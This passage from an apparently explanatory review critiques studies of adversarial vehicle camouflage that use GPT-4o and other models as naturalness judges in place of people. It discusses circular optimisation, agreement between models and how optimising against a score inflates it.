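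GPT-4o then scored 5,000 images, and Xie and colleagues trained a smaller network to predict its scores. They call the result the first human preference dataset for camouflage, but none of the scores came from people. The evidence that GPT-4o's scores match human judgement depends on the seven averages, which are too few to establish this firmly. The 95% margin of error around 0.93 runs from about 0.61 to 0.99, and the researchers chose the prompt that did best on those same images.

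A later comparison in the paper provides a partial check, because both volunteers and GPT-4o rated nine camouflages, including UYE. The correlation between the two sets of averages is about 0.76. GPT-4o rated UYE clearly highest, at 5.9, followed by DAC at 5.1. The volunteers rated DAC slightly higher than UYE, at 6.1 to 6.0.

GPT-4o also gave UYE a higher naturalness score than a car with no camouflage (5.2). In PAN, by contrast, people rated clean cars far above all five attacks. Xie and colleagues' volunteers did not rate the plain car in this comparison, so it is unknown whether they would also have rated it below UYE. GPT-4o may have given higher scores to cars that blended into the street, which is closer to a measure of unobtrusiveness than of naturalness.

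### Why a model should not grade its own pupil

UYE's design is circular. GPT-4o's scores trained the smaller network, that network guided the software that made the camouflage, and GPT-4o then graded the result. If GPT-4o overrates blurry grey patterns, the smaller network will learn the same bias, the software will make the camouflage greyer and blurrier, and GPT-4o will give it a high score, so no step in the process can reveal the error.

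One test left out the constraint that kept the camouflage close to its original background-matching pattern. In that test, adding the smaller network's score to the calculation raised GPT-4o's rating from 3.8 to 6.3, but the share of attention that a separate gaze-prediction model assigned to the car barely changed, from 0.395 to 0.393. This is what one would expect if the camouflage had mainly been fitted to GPT-4o's ratings. However, predicted gaze does not measure naturalness either, and people did not rate these versions.

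The volunteers liked the finished camouflage, so it looked natural to people as well as scoring well with a model. But much of its appeal may come from the background-matching pattern the method started with, because people in the first study rated the car with only that pattern highest of the seven.

Other papers also use models in place of human judges. *MAGIC* (2024) reports that a language model gave its patches average naturalness scores of 0.89 to 0.99 in six environments. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of patches for infrared cameras, used a GPT-5-based judge with a five-point scale and left larger tests with people to future work.

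Using several models may not solve the problem, because they may make the same mistakes. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, pairs of models agreed on 84% to 98% of 100 examples when asked whether an answer matched an image. The two OpenAI models agreed most often. This agreement does not show that people would make the same judgements.

### What happens when attackers optimise the score

Even a score based on real human ratings becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Suppose a score equals true naturalness plus a random error. Software that picks the highest-scoring pattern from thousands will tend to pick one whose error raises its score. If true naturalness and the errors both follow bell curves, the share of the gain in score that reflects true naturalness is roughly the square of the correlation between the two. That share would be about 56% with a correlation of 0.75, and about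 18% with a correlation of 0.43.

Automatic scores could match human judgement less well on actual attacks than on ordinary patterns. An optimiser can follow a score's gradient towards unfamiliar patterns that exploit the score's errors, just as an adversarial patch exploits a detector's.

Li and colleagues' own experiment shows that some of the gain can be real. They added DPA's score to the calculation for the DAS car camouflage and asked 11 new people to rate the results. With a suitable weight on the score, the average rating was 18.93% higher than for the original DAS, a statistically significant difference, and the attack became slightly stronger. A smaller weight had no detectable effect.

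The paper reports the same 18.93% for a larger weight and calls that result significant at the 5% level, but the test statistic falls just short of that level. The identical percentage may be a copying error. DPA had also learned from ratings of DAS cars, so the experiment tested it on images similar to its training data. The experiment had few participants and covered only one attack.

Someone designing a patch for an indoor robot would not have this advantage. Han and colleagues, for example, had no human ratings to compare with their automatic scores for robot-arm patches. DPA was trained only on cars, and even moving from simulated cars to a toy one cut its correlation with people's ratings by more than two fifths.
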